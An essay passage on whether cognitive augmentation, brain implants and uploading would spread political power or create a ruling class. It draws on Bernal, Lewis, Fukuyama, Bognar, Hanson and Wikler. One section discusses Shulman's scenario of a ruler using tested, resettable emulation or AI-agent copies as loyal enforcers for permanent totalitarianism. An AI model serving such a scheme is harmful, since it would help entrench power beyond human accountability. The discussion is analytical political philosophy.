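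Iodized salt is probably the best existing example of cognitive enhancement that spreads ability more evenly, and it needs no implant. Savulescu reports that iodine deficiency in pregnancy lowers the child's IQ by 10 to 15 points, that one person in three worldwide gets too little iodine, and that adding it to salt costs two or three cents per person per year.

Gains like these can change who has power over whom. A woman who can work out her benefits from an official leaflet depends less on the official, however clever the official is. But Savulescu's standard is that everyone has enough, not that nobody gets too far ahead, so everybody could have a fair go in a country where a small group of merged people makes all the important decisions.

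Savulescu also suggests that public enhancement would increase solidarity. A musician whose talent came from state enhancement rather than luck would owe something to the fellow citizens who paid for it. But she might feel indebted to the government of the day instead, and a ruler would welcome citizens who thought they owed him their intelligence.

### When everyone has more of it

Whether universal augmentation spreads power also depends on what people gain from it. Some gains are positional goods, whose value to the holder depends on others having less of them. Bostrom and Roache use height as an example. A taller man may enjoy social advantages, but if everyone grows three inches, nobody is better off, and everyone has paid for the treatment and taken its risks. Speed in sport is even more purely positional, since a drug that makes every sprinter 10 percent faster doesn't change who wins.

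If everyone's memory improved equally, no student would gain an advantage in exams, but all of them would remember more of what they learned and more of their own lives. Bostrom and Roache say the same of health and intelligence, which help people compete but are also worth having for other reasons. They conclude that the more positional a good is, the less reason society has to promote it, so society has much more reason to promote better memory than extra height.

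Power over other people is relative, which is a problem for the egalitarian case. Only one candidate wins an election, and the side with the better lawyers tends to win, however good lawyers are in general. If augmentation raises everyone's abilities by the same amount, people will be better off, but the same people will probably be in charge. For power to spread, weaker people have to gain more than stronger ones, or ordinary people have to become able to do something their rulers rely on them not doing, such as understanding a government budget.

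The philosopher Allen Buchanan thinks the debate about enhancement has paid too much attention to competition. As Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues explain in *Enhancement and Civic Virtue* (2014), he rejects what he calls the Personal Goods Assumption. This is the view, which critics of enhancement tend to hold, that the benefits go mostly to the enhanced person, who gains by beating somebody else to a job. Buchanan compares enhancement to education and farming techniques, which benefited others too because they made people more productive, meaning better at using what they have to create things they value. A chemist who thinks more clearly may discover a medicine that helps patients who are not enhanced themselves.

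Buchanan's argument gives well-off people a selfish reason to want others enhanced, and an egalitarian movement needs reasons like that. But people who produce more don't necessarily receive more. A factory owner whose workers become twice as productive may raise their pay, or he may keep the extra profit and use it to gain influence, for example by buying a newspaper.

Fernandez-Garcia's doctoral thesis, *Germline cognitive and moral enhancements* (2017), starts from a just society as John Rawls describes it, in which economic inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst off. She argues that genetic enhancement in such a society could widen people's opportunities and produce more wealth to share. She doesn't think market stimulus and trickle-down would be enough to prevent growing inequality. So in her account, augmentation helps the worst off in a society whose institutions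 already make sure they benefit.

### Better citizens

Jefferson and colleagues, who include Savulescu, offer a more political argument. A civic virtue is a quality that somebody needs in order to be a good citizen. Some civic virtues are cognitive, like knowing what the candidates propose and being able to judge it. Others are matters of feeling and motivation, like tolerance, solidarity and bothering to vote. Their argument goes roughly like this:

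1. Drugs or brain stimulation that improve learning would help people get more out of their education.
2. Better-educated people know more about politics and are better at judging it.
3. Better-informed people also tend to be more tolerant and to take a more active part in politics.
4. So widespread enhancement would make democracies work better, which benefits everyone.

Only the third step needs evidence. Jefferson and colleagues cite a research review that found informed citizens are more likely to accept democratic norms, vote and attend local meetings. They recognise that this might be only a correlation, since politically engaged families may raise children who are both well educated and good citizens. In reply, they point to an international study of the second half of the twentieth century, which concluded that education and cognitive ability promote democracy, the rule of law and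 political freedom.

Even if that is right, it is evidence about education, not drugs. Students may become tolerant because they spend years arguing with people who disagree with them, and a pill doesn't provide that experience. Ritalin has been used for decades with no visible increase in civic virtue. Jefferson and colleagues reply that doctors have mostly prescribed it for children with attention problems, not alongside civic education, and that its laboratory effects may not carry over to ordinary life. These are fair points, but the argument then depends on drugs that don't exist yet.

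On this argument, enhancing only the leaders wouldn't be enough, because voters have to notice when a brilliant leader becomes corrupt, and that is hard. They might not even elect her, since there is some evidence that people dislike candidates who are more than about 20 IQ points cleverer than they are.

A more worrying possibility is that only an elite gets the enhancements and uses its political skill for itself. A group that understands how politics works could lobby and manipulate people more effectively. Jefferson and colleagues say governments could distribute enhancements evenly, and that if cleverer people are also more cooperative, even an enhanced elite would do some good. They also argue that political knowledge can't be purely competitive, because then a country in which every group became better informed would be no better run than before, which is hard to believe. Groups also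 often share interests, so an elite that campaigns for sensible economic management helps nearly everyone.

This shows that an enhanced elite could benefit other people, but not that those people would keep their share of power, since a tolerant and public-spirited elite could still rule permanently. Rich and poor both benefit from avoiding a banking crisis, but their interests overlap much less on inheritance tax or on who should pay for the next generation of implants. On those questions, the better lobbyist wins at someone else's expense.

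### The enhanced elite and the drug evidence

Bostrom and Roache accept that people with radically enhanced minds might gain vast advantages in income, strategic planning and influence over others, and so "socially significant amounts of power". But they think a society split into two tiers is rather far-fetched.

One of their reasons is that people would choose different enhancements and so fall along a continuum rather than into two camps. This is probably true, but wealth is a continuum too, and the people at the top still have far more influence than everyone else. They also point out that societies already contain groups that could come into conflict but often don't, such as tall and short people, men and women, or the educated and the uneducated. Men and women are a poor example, because men held nearly all political power for most of recorded history without anything like a war between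 the sexes. We can therefore learn little about who rules from the absence of conflict.

Their most important reason is the empirical claim that biomedical enhancements tend to help people who start from a low level the most, because correcting a specific weakness is easier than improving a brain that already works very well. If so, giving everyone the same drug would narrow the gap.

The evidence behind this claim is thin. Bostrom and Roache don't say how much more the weaker performers gained. They cite two studies of modafinil, a drug for the sleep disorder narcolepsy that also improves alertness and memory. One, by Randall, Shneerson and File, is cautiously titled *Cognitive Effects of Modafinil in Student Volunteers May Depend on IQ*. Because the volunteers were students, even the lower scorers were quite possibly above the national average. Weaker performers can also appear to gain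 more when a test is too easy, because people who score near the maximum have little room to improve.

Later philosophical work mostly repeats the finding rather than testing it. In *Distributive justice and cognitive enhancement in lower, normal intelligence*, Dunlop and Savulescu (2015) extend it to most cognitive-enhancing drugs and call it an "inverted U effect", in which people gain more the further below average they start. They cite the same two modafinil studies. Jefferson and colleagues write that the effects of such drugs outside the laboratory are not well understood. The review *Cognitive Enhancement* warns that many methods have small effects and that many will probably turn out to be less effective than their promoters claim. The pattern may be real, but it is a weak basis for predicting who will hold power.

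It is also unclear whether the people with most to gain would get the drugs. Regulators approve medicines for diseases, so a healthy person who wants one needs a diagnosis or a sympathetic doctor, and Bostrom and Roache note that well-connected and well-informed people are better at finding one. Savulescu cites a 2008 online survey of 1,400 readers of the scientific journal Nature, who are unlikely to be at the bottom of the ability range. About one in five had used prescription drugs to improve their focus, concentration or memory.

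The pattern also may not extend to brain-computer interfaces. A drug adjusts the brain a person already has, and if a good brain is hard to improve, that limits how far the best performers can pull ahead. A link to an outside computer doesn't have this limit, because the computer can keep improving. Bostrom and Roache set aside the most extreme forms of enhancement, such as creating vastly superhuman machines, which they say raise special risks. Merging with AI is much closer to those cases than to taking modafinil.

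### Who would have to agree

All of these proposals depend on people in power choosing to act. A government has to fund the devices through taxes and keep the public version from falling too far behind the private one. People who already have an advantage may prefer to keep it. Falling prices could spread the devices without government action, but poorer people might still get worse ones.

In the interview with Vilaça and colleagues, Hughes says outcomes could range from extremely equal to extremely unequal, and that Donald Trump's election showed him American democracy was much more fragile than he had expected. He had also hoped that arguments about technology would create a new kind of politics, separate from left and right. His *Democratic Transhumanism* listed possible allies in 2006, including disabled people who want assistive technology, feminists and campaigners for drug law reform.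 That politics did not appear, and he now thinks people's views on technology follow their views on religion, nationalism and sexuality, so public augmentation would have to win support from existing parties.

Hughes's writing on basic income suggests how hard that would be. Vilaça quotes his prediction that a coalition of left and right could form behind the idea, but would probably collapse once people saw how much money the state would have to take from somebody to pay for it. Hughes also observes that generous welfare states, such as Denmark, guard their borders. A country that gave every citizen an implant might be very equal internally while being far ahead of its neighbours.

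Those in power don't always refuse. Undemocratic governments paid for mass schooling, partly because they wanted literate workers and soldiers, and Buchanan's point about productivity gives today's rulers a similar motive. But a ruler may want better engineers without wanting better voters, and could pay for implants that help people concentrate at work while banning those that help them organise. China moved quickly to bring the Neuracle implant into its health insurance system, which is good news for paralysed patients but gives them no more say in how the country is run. The civic virtue argument is therefore least likely to persuade the governments whose citizens have most to gain from it.

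Savulescu's most radical suggestion is to use drugs or other means to increase empathy and fairness, changing the dispositions that make people create inequality. No reliable method exists, and nobody can compel the people whose dispositions matter most to take the treatment. *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou*, a review of the debate, quotes a critic who thinks moral enhancement is too dangerous without an educated, empowered citizenry and probably unnecessary with one. The critic is right that such a citizenry has to come first, but seems to dismiss enhancement too easily, because even good citizens could be better. Jefferson and colleagues also worry that a state in charge of enhancement might violate people's rights over their bodies or fail to prevent misuse, and they accept that these risks may defeat the case for state promotion.

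The egalitarians' best answer is to act early. Hughes argues that even a basic income of a dollar a month would be worth setting up, because the payment system would already exist when a crisis made people want a larger income. A right to publicly funded augmentation would likewise be easiest to pass now, while it costs almost nothing and no augmented class exists to vote against it. But without an augmented class, few voters have a reason to demand that right yet.

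## The case that augmentation would create a ruling class

The fear that augmentation would divide people into rulers and ruled is older than the word "transhumanism". J. D. Bernal, a British crystallographer and Marxist, described the possibility in 1929 and didn't seem much troubled by it. Later writers made the fear famous, but several described a ruling class without explaining how it would gain power. That explanation matters more than the description, because a group can be cleverer and healthier than everyone else without having power over them.

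### Bernal's human zoo

Bernal's *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* describes an elite that merges with machines, whereas most of the older writers worried about breeding or genes. Bernal starts with a physiologist whose body is beyond repair. Surgeons keep his brain alive in a short cylinder and attach its nerves to electrical apparatus, so he can see through telescopes and move machinery by will. Later, people connect their brains by wire or radio and form "a hierarchy of minds", in which some minds keep the others working. Bernal expects transformed people to take control of the medical profession that performs the operation, which would presumably let them decide who else gets it.

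Bernal expects scientists to gain political power through their expertise. At first they will only advise governments, but as psychology improves, he thinks advice will work better than force, and real authority will move to the advisers. A public with plenty to eat and enjoy will happily leave the machinery to them, and they will keep the public in "a perfect docility under the appearance of perfect freedom". Then the technicians and those who think like them, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, will begin altering their bodies. By the time everyone else notices that something frightening has happened, it will be too late to stop it. If the altered people move into space, the Earth might become "a human zoo" whose inhabitants don't know they are in one. If there isn't room for both groups, he thinks the better-organised one may have to reduce the other's numbers in self-defence.

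He argues that earlier aristocracies didn't last because they differed only superficially from the people below them and had stopped improving, so others imitated them and caught up. An augmented class would last only if outsiders couldn't copy its advantages, or if it kept improving faster than they could imitate it.

Bernal also saw two obstacles. First, scientists need many assistants and a steady supply of brilliant recruits, and since nobody can identify future geniuses at birth, they depend on the education of the whole population. Second, scientists are attached to the rest of humanity and would be shocked to hear that they were founding a new species. He expected both obstacles to weaken once scientific institutions had their own money and were accountable to no one, which he thought most likely under a future Soviet state.

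The Soviet Union's history is a bad precedent for Bernal. The physicists who built its atomic bomb had enormous budgets and were about as indispensable as experts get, but they worked under Lavrentiy Beria, who had run the secret police. Rulers who need experts can often control them with ordinary threats and rewards. Bernal would need to explain why the altered experts couldn't be controlled the same way, and his best answer is probably that they would be in space, out of the rulers' reach.

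### Power over people not yet born

The best-known philosophical statement of this fear is C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, a set of wartime lectures (republished by Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2015). Lewis argues that "Man's power over Nature" is always the power of particular people, who may or may not let others benefit from it. An aeroplane gives power to whoever owns it, and everyone else may be a target for its bombs. Likewise, if scientists learn to reshape human nature, some people will be making other people what they please.

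Lewis then argues that every generation affects its successors, who can't affect it in return. If one generation gained full control over heredity and upbringing, all later ones would be its subjects, however wonderful their machines, because it would have already decided how they would use them. Only a minority of that generation would make the decisions, so the conquest of nature would end in "the rule of a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions of men". Lewis insists that he isn't complaining about abuse, since good people would have the same power and public ownership would only transfer it to the government.

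The few hundred, whom Lewis calls the Conditioners, would also choose what their subjects regard as right. Lewis thinks this would leave the Conditioners without any morality of their own, because they would see duty as one more thing they know how to produce and would have only impulse left to act on. This part of the argument is much weaker, since plenty of people believe that evolution produced their conscience and keep their promises anyway. But rulers who could edit their subjects' sense of justice would be dangerous even if they had a conscience, because nobody would tell them they were being unjust.

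Lewis's argument about generations assumes changes that later people can't undo. Descendants who dislike an implant could take it out, so the dead would have less power over them than over people with edited genes. But a living company might have more power over them. Lewis notes with relief that educational planners have always failed because real children are so stubborn. When people find a way around an implant, its maker can send out an update, whereas a dead planner can't respond.

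The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas moved the argument from whole generations to a single parent and child in *The Future of Human Nature*, published in German in 2001. Parents have always tried to shape their children, but a girl whose parents pushed her towards music can argue with them as she grows up and reject what they wanted. If they chose her genes for the same purpose, she has nobody to argue with, because the decision is part of her body and she can't reverse it. Habermas thinks this would damage her sense of being the author of her own life and create a new kind of inequality, since the designed person can never change places with the designer.

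Habermas argues that a designer, unlike chance, has intentions for us. This is his answer to the objection that nobody chooses their own genes and that a gift for music doesn't force anyone to play. He seems right, but his argument doesn't show that design would create a ruling class. If every couple designs its own children, there are as many designers as parents. The hold that Habermas describes would become political power only if a few people, such as ministry officials or the engineers of a dominant company, designed everyone's children. His objection mostly doesn't apply to implants in adults, because an adult can agree to the operation, but a child whose parents chose an implant would be in much the same position as the musical girl.

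### Saddles, spurs and the "genobility"

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama supplied the most quoted image when he asked what would happen to political rights if we could "breed some people with saddles on their backs, and others with boots and spurs". He was reworking a line by Thomas Jefferson, who wrote in 1826 that people are not born this way. Jefferson had borrowed it from Richard Rumbold, an English rebel who said something similar on the scaffold in 1685.

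Fukuyama argues that people accept equal rights because they believe everyone shares a "human essence that dwarfs manifest differences in skin color, beauty, and even intelligence", as Bostrom quotes him. On his view, if that essence changed, the reason for equal rights would be lost. According to Walker's *Notes on 'Our Posthuman Future', by Francis Fukuyama*, his main concern is genetic engineering of the whole species. In *Our Posthuman Future*, a talk on his book of the same name, Fukuyama (2002) therefore wants to allow therapy but steer technology away from redesigning people.

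A reply in Reason, a libertarian magazine, is that political equality never rested on biology. Tyranny and slavery were common when everybody was unenhanced, and liberal law now applies equally to the brilliant and the dim. Jefferson wrote that all men are created equal while holding more than a hundred people in slavery, so a shared essence isn't enough to secure equal rights. Fukuyama could still say that a shared essence is necessary, because campaigners against slavery appealed to a common humanity and would have had a harder time without it. But even if he is right, he has shown only that the enhanced might lose a reason to treat others as equals, not that they would be entitled or able to rule.

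Fukuyama comes closer to describing a mechanism in a 2004 article for Foreign Policy, where he asks whether anyone could safely hold back once some people move ahead. He expects that people in the poorest countries won't have access to biotechnology, whatever rights they have. This explains how a gap might open between enhanced and unenhanced people, but not why the enhanced people would rule.

The American law professor Maxwell Mehlman explained in more detail how such a class could form, and called it a "genobility", a nobility based on genes. In his account, wealthy parents buy genetic enhancements for their children, who do better at school and work, earn more, and buy further enhancements for their own children, who have already inherited the first ones. The advantage grows with each generation until hardly anyone from a poorer family can rise. Poorer citizens then stop believing that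 they have a fair chance, and Mehlman thinks democracy depends on that belief. The result could be rule by the enhanced or a revolt against them.

This mechanism is real, but it depends on inheritance, so it fits genes much better than implants. It also works only if the rich can buy something others can't, and a government could change that by subsidising it.

### An underclass that nobody planned

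Bognar (2025), in *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, argues that a divided society could emerge even if everyone had access to enhancement, so subsidies might not be enough to prevent one. But Bognar, a philosopher at Stockholm University, also complains that people who warn of a genetic ruling class have never plausibly explained how it would arise. He points out that a would-be tyrant would find it cheaper and quicker to build drones than to breed supersoldiers, who get ill and may rebel. He also thinks the usual story is somewhat circular, because it starts from the premise that only an elite can get the technology and doesn't explain why the government let that happen.

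So he makes the starting conditions as favourable as he can. The enhancements are safe, affordable and perhaps subsidised, and they really do make people cleverer, healthier and longer-lived. Nobody has to use them. The country is a liberal democracy with free elections, a working health service and competent regulators. His one unfavourable assumption is that citizens deeply distrust governments, companies and experts, and that rival political groups get their news from different places. The path from there to an underclass goes roughly as follows:

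1. The science is hard to understand, the government is heavily involved, and a few large companies sell the treatments. Each of these facts puts distrustful people off.
2. Common beliefs put off more of them. Many people think that genes define human nature and that altering them destroys human dignity, or that nature is kind and technology dangerous. People also mind losses more than they value gains, so improving a healthy body looks like a bad gamble.
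3. Educated people are somewhat less prone to these beliefs and more inclined to trust institutions, so they use the treatments more.
4. Politicians exploit the distrust, and refusing becomes a sign of loyalty to one's group.
5. The enhanced pull ahead and cooperate mainly with each other. Those who refuse lose out on good jobs, and over time they come to form a large underclass, though they keep all their legal rights.

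Bognar takes the refusal of mRNA COVID-19 vaccines as a model. Many people refused them during the pandemic, some because they thought the vaccines would alter their genes, even though hundreds of millions had already taken them without harm.

Bognar offers Fukuyama's reasoning about genes and dignity as an example of the beliefs in the second step. If Fukuyama's warnings about saddles and spurs persuade half the population to refuse augmentation, they help to create the society he warns against. They would prevent it only by persuading nearly everybody.

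The vaccine comparison has limits. A vaccine's benefit is easy to overlook because it is an illness that doesn't happen, but parents would notice if the neighbours' children were all doing brilliantly, and some would change their minds. With genetic enhancement, they could then help only children they hadn't yet had. An adult can get an implant at any age, so refusing one needn't disadvantage a family for generations. On the other hand, brain surgery is more alarming than an injection. Bognar's argument also depends on the refusers being wrong, and it isn't irrational to refuse a device because its maker could alter it or switch it off.

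### Whether a liberal state could object

Bognar asks what such a state should do, and finds it hard to explain what has gone wrong using the main theories of distributive justice, which concern who should get what. Rawls requires three things of a just society. Everyone must have the same basic liberties, people with equal talent who make an equal effort must have an equal chance of good positions, and economic inequalities must benefit the worst off. Bognar thinks the society he describes meets the first requirement, because the unenhanced can still vote and speak freely. It may well meet the third too, because cleverer and healthier people are likely to produce inventions and growth that benefit everyone.

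He finds the second more puzzling, since enhanced and unenhanced people can't compete on equal terms. But the rule, as he states it, covers people with equal talent, and enhancement makes their talents unequal. A strict reader could conclude that his society breaks none of Rawls's rules, which would be even more uncomfortable than his own conclusion.

The state might compensate people who refused augmentation, but Bognar doubts that they can fairly ask for payment after turning down something that works and is available to anyone. The state also cannot declare them incompetent and decide for them, because that would quickly lead to coercion and the state would no longer be liberal.

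Bognar next considers luck egalitarians, who think inequality is unjust if it comes from bad luck and acceptable if it comes from people's own choices. Refusing enhancement is hard to classify. Someone who grows up among people who distrust doctors will probably distrust them too, which looks like bad luck, but we also expect adults to respond to evidence. Bognar tries the philosopher Shlomi Segall's test, which counts a disadvantage as bad luck if society couldn't reasonably expect the person to avoid it. He suggests that everyone in a liberal society could agree that it is unreasonable to expect people to use enhancements, since that is a private matter. He concludes that the disadvantages of refusing are chosen, and that the state has no duty of justice to reduce them.

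This seems to get the test backwards. If society can't reasonably expect people to enhance themselves, it can't reasonably expect them to avoid the disadvantages of being unenhanced. Those disadvantages then count as bad luck, and the state owes the refusers something after all. Their children have an even stronger claim. A woman whose parents refused before she was born didn't choose to be unenhanced, yet Bognar mostly writes as though the unenhanced had decided for themselves. Luck egalitarians can therefore object to the society he describes more than he allows, at least from the second generation on.

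But they would mainly offer the underclass compensation, and people can receive a generous cheque every month from a government they have no influence over. Relational equality is the ideal that citizens stand as equals, with none able to dominate another, whatever each one owns. It allows someone to object to the hierarchy itself, however it came about, even if those at the bottom freely agreed to it.

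Bognar first responds that his story contains no domination. The two groups might mostly ignore each other, or even separate. Relational egalitarians can answer that this wouldn't last, because differences in ability would become differences in wealth and then in political power. Bognar accepts this prediction for the sake of argument, but says it leaves them with a dilemma, because liberal states are supposed to be neutral between their citizens' ideas of a good life. A state that restricts enhancement to prevent a hierarchy sides with people who think changing genes is wrong, while one that leaves the matter to individuals respects everyone's choices but lets the hierarchy form. He also considers calling the result a structural injustice, one that arises from ordinary behaviour without anybody intending it, but he thinks any remedy would again have to coerce people or reward irrationality.

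He offers no solution. He concludes that standard liberal theories either give no grounds for objecting to the society or bring basic liberal values into conflict, and that political theorists should stop being complacent about this.

The dilemma arises only if restricting enhancement is the only way to prevent domination. A state could leave enhancement alone and make it harder to turn ability into power, for example by limiting political donations, reserving some seats in parliament for citizens chosen by lot, or giving every worker a vote on the company board. These measures are compatible with liberal neutrality because they take no position on whether people should edit their genes. In practice, though, enforcement may not be enough to restrain people who are far cleverer than those who write the rules.

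The path Bognar describes also leads more clearly to an underclass than to a ruling class. In a democracy a large underclass would have many votes, and he acknowledges in a footnote that the unenhanced might prevail, perhaps by backing politicians who exploit their distrust of elites. The enhanced would then have better jobs and longer lives, but the majority would set their taxes.

### A few hundred people, copied

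Being more numerous protects the majority only while an elite can't multiply at will. Uploading would remove that protection, because anyone who can run a mind on a computer can also copy it. The economist Robin Hanson has worked out the consequences in most detail. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, he calls uploaded minds "ems", short for emulations, and thinks they could displace humans from most jobs within perhaps a century.

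A company that needs a thousand programmers could upload one excellent programmer and make a thousand copies of her. Since any employer could do the same, wages would fall until they barely covered the cost of the computers that run these uploaded workers, or ems. Employers would want only the best, so most ems would be copies of "the best few hundred humans", as Hanson says in Klein (2016), *Q&A With Robin Hanson*. They would typically run at 1,000 times human speed, and most would last a few hours before they ended or retired. The economy would double every few weeks, and the era may last only a year or two by the human calendar. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* puts the number of originals at up to a thousand, with perhaps billions or trillions of copies of each.

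Lewis and Hanson both imagined a few hundred people, but Lewis's were rulers, while Hanson's are mostly workers who earn just enough to exist. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Hanson expects copying to reduce wage inequality, since the most talented em is as easy to copy as any other, but not necessarily wealth inequality. In Hanson and Hughes (2007), *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*, he denies ever saying that a successful elite would rule. James Hughes, who had accused him of designing an elitist utopia, replied that he already felt unaccountable elites were deciding his future, and that this scenario would make things much worse.

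The debate raised a difficulty for anyone who wants to keep such a society democratic. Hughes wanted to redistribute from rich to poor, and Hanson kept asking him who the poor were. A million copies of one man, each earning almost nothing, could be a million of the poorest people alive or a single very successful one. Voting raises the same problem. If every copy has a vote, whoever can afford the most hardware can win any election by copying himself. If each clan of copies has only one vote, the countless copies who make up nearly the whole working population share a few hundred votes, and billions of biological humans can outvote them. Hughes suggested a parliament with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies, and admitted that he found the prospect very troubling.

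He would also limit copying and working hours by law. Hanson answered that the only way to raise wages far above the cost of running an em is to prevent most ems from existing, which would take population controls far harsher than China's. He found it hard to imagine regulators raising wages to more than ten times the unregulated level, because evading the rules would become so profitable.

Biological humans have no work in this world, but Hanson expects them to be rich as a group because their investments would grow with the economy. Those without investments or insurance would be in trouble, so he urges everyone to get some beforehand. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2016), says this means that ems would dominate humans no more than ordinary workers dominate shareholders. But shareholders depend on courts and police to protect their property, and in an em economy those would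 presumably be ems too. At a thousand times human speed, an em parliament could debate for nearly three years in one human day, and the entire em era might end before a human shareholder's lawsuit came to trial.

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) gives Hanson's reasons for thinking humans would keep their property anyway. Rich ems would hesitate to confiscate it in case they were next, and retired ems, who like humans live slowly on their savings, would lobby for the same interests. These considerations are sensible and protect many wealthy minorities today, but they didn't protect Uganda's Asian minority, whose businesses Idi Amin seized in 1972.

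The reviewer, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, worries more about power over the ems. Hanson expects little slavery, because employers gain nothing from owning workers who cost almost nothing to hire. Alexander points out that whoever runs an em's software could alter its mind, for instance by keeping it permanently focused on its task or controlling its sense of reward. He considers this worse than slavery, since a slave can at least want to be free. The people with access to the software would then rule, and a worker would gain no power from being copied a billion times.

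Hanson's book puts the odds of its forecast being completely accurate at less than one in a thousand, according to Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*. His most important assumption is that uploading comes before human-level AI, which he thought would probably take centuries. Alexander objected that engineers usually build new machines before they understand the biology, as they built aeroplanes before they understood how birds fly. Ten years later, Alexander looks right. AI agents already do skilled work, while the Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) says only that scientists could emulate a small animal's brain in the next several years and that a human emulation might happen in our lifetime. If AI does the work first, nobody needs a billion copies of a good programmer, and the few hundred people who would have been copied never become important.

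Cost also affects who would be in charge. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) gives a budget of about $100 billion for mapping the wiring of a whole human brain. Only a government or one of the largest companies could pay that, and the funder would choose the first person to be copied. Prices are falling fast, so this advantage may not last, but in an economy that doubles every few weeks, a short lead could be enough to take power.

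### Loyal copies

Every ruler so far has needed the help of soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, explains how a ruler might use copies of emulated brains to do without people who could disobey or defect. This could produce a regime that nobody can overthrow.

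The ruler begins with one emulation and tests its loyalty exhaustively, by staging situations and inspecting its software directly. He then saves it and makes as many copies as he needs. Experience might gradually change what a copy believes, so each one works for a short time before he deletes it and starts a fresh copy from the same file. The army, the bureaucracy and the police could all be copies of the same trusted person, with perhaps one copy watching each of the other residents. Shulman says that such a force could protect a liberal democratic constitution or maintain "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

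This works smoothly only if the copies accept deletion, and Shulman gives reasons to think some would. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. To someone with that view, deletion may feel like losing the memory of an evening. Others might be willing to die for a cause, as soldiers are. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of copies that will sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

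He also thinks competition would favour superorganisms. An employer could save a copy of a worker at her most alert and use a fresh copy for every short task, which might multiply output several times. In war the advantage could be greater. If a country could destroy its enemy by striking first, but would lose 90 percent of its inhabitants to retaliation, ordinary people would each face a nine in ten chance of death. A superorganism would lose copies that it could replace once it built new hardware, so it might well attack.

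Hanson disputes nearly all of this in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias. Organisations can share values within a small team but rarely across a nation, which suggests that sharing them on a large scale is difficult. Copies that are repeatedly reset to the same saved state can't build on what they learn, and copies that keep working and adapt to different jobs may be impossible to merge back into one mind. Evolution has long favoured loyalty to groups, so making people even more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. Contracts and property rights already provide most of the benefits of coordination. He concludes that copying might make organisations somewhat larger, but he sees no reason to expect one to take over the world.

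These objections are strong against superorganisms as businesses but weaker against superorganisms as police. A company whose workers never learn will lose to its competitors, but a palace guard doesn't have to innovate, and a dictator who has already disarmed everyone else has no competitors. Contracts don't help him much either, because someone has to enforce them, and he is unsure whether his enforcers will obey.

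Loyal copies would have weaknesses. A guard restored from the same saved file every day can't remember yesterday's investigation and must rely on notes, which gives whoever writes them considerable power over the guard. An argument or trick that makes one copy disloyal will probably work on all of them. Copying a devoted servant would be safer than copying an ambitious ruler, since each copy of the ruler might think it should give the orders. Even then, somebody has to look after the saved file, and replacing it would amount to a coup. A ruler could try the same thing with AI agents, which are already easy to copy and restart, so the danger could arise before uploading is possible.

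Shulman sees benefits too. Two countries that distrust each other could have teams of copies from both sides check that neither was building forbidden weapons, then return the inspectors to their saved state so that they gave away no other secrets. If enough powers joined in, they might prevent ruthless competition in which emulations gradually lose everything that humans value. He recommends carefully selecting and testing the first emulations for benevolence. That is probably good advice, but the people selecting them would be much like Lewis's Conditioners, a handful of people in one generation deciding what everyone after them will care about.

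## Whether greater ability would justify greater authority

Augmented people could take power without any right to it, by force or by being better at business and politics. A dictator guarded by loyal copies doesn't need anyone to agree that he deserves to rule. A separate worry is that augmented people would have a right to rule. If they understood the world far better than everyone else, perhaps they ought to make more of the decisions, and an ordinary adult who objected would be like a ten-year-old demanding to drive.

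Whether greater ability would justify greater authority matters even to people who care only about who ends up in charge, because rulers who think they are entitled to rule are harder to shame, and subjects who agree with them need less policing. British officials defended their rule over India partly by claiming that Indians weren't yet fit to govern themselves. That claim was false, but it might be true if a much more able augmented class made it about everyone else.

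### Wikler's argument from competence

In a 2009 book chapter, the philosopher Daniel Wikler asked whether civil liberties depend on people having roughly equal mental abilities. Bostrom and Savulescu (2009), in *Human Enhancement Ethics*, their introduction to the same book, explain that Wikler doesn't think equal civic status requires equal intelligence. His argument concerns how societies treat adults who don't count as competent, and it goes roughly like this:

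1. Societies restrict the liberties of adults they judge mentally incompetent. They may stop them from voting, making certain financial decisions or going where they like.
2. Hardly anyone disputes that such restrictions can be justified.
3. Enhancement might produce a large population who are as far above today's normal adult as that adult is above someone now judged incompetent.
4. So that population might be justified in restricting the liberties of normal adults.

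Bostrom and Savulescu describe Wikler's conclusion as a tentative yes. In some circumstances, the enhanced might even have a duty to treat the rest paternalistically, overruling them for their own good.

Whether greater ability would justify greater authority depends largely on what makes someone competent. On a threshold view, people are competent if they have enough of certain abilities, such as understanding a choice and roughly foreseeing its consequences, however able others are. On a relative view, people are competent if they can cope with what their society demands, so someone whose abilities stay the same can become incompetent if those demands rise.

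A hypothetical bookkeeper manages her own pension. She compares the charges on three funds and picks one, which she is competent to do on either view. Then most people get implants linked to AI, and pension contracts change to suit them. A typical contract now has thousands of conditional clauses that its holder must renegotiate every few hours. The bookkeeper has no implant, and although she understands money as well as ever, she will probably lose her savings within a month. On the threshold view she is still competent and entitled to make that mistake, whereas on the relative view she needs a guardian.

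The threshold view looks much safer for the bookkeeper, but Wikler thinks neither view gives ordinary people a secure right to run their own lives in such a society. Streiffer (2010), reviewing the book, calls this conclusion depressing. Under the threshold view, somebody has to decide where the threshold goes. Today nearly every adult can reach it, in a society that people of ordinary ability designed for themselves, but a far more able majority could ask why it should stay at that level. Wikler also suggests that insisting on self-determination might be unfair to the enhanced because it could burden them, for instance by requiring them to keep pensions simple for the bookkeeper's sake.

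The third step of the argument requires a very large gap in ability. Plato and Aristotle saw nothing unjust in a hierarchical society. Philosophers since Locke and Kant have mostly rejected hierarchy, but *Child in the Moral Order* (Schrag, 1977) argues that the modern case against paternalism towards adults assumes that no differences between adults come close to the difference between adults and children. That assumption has been safe so far. An implant that made its users slightly quicker wouldn't threaten it, but merging with a superhuman AI might.

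### The liberal reply

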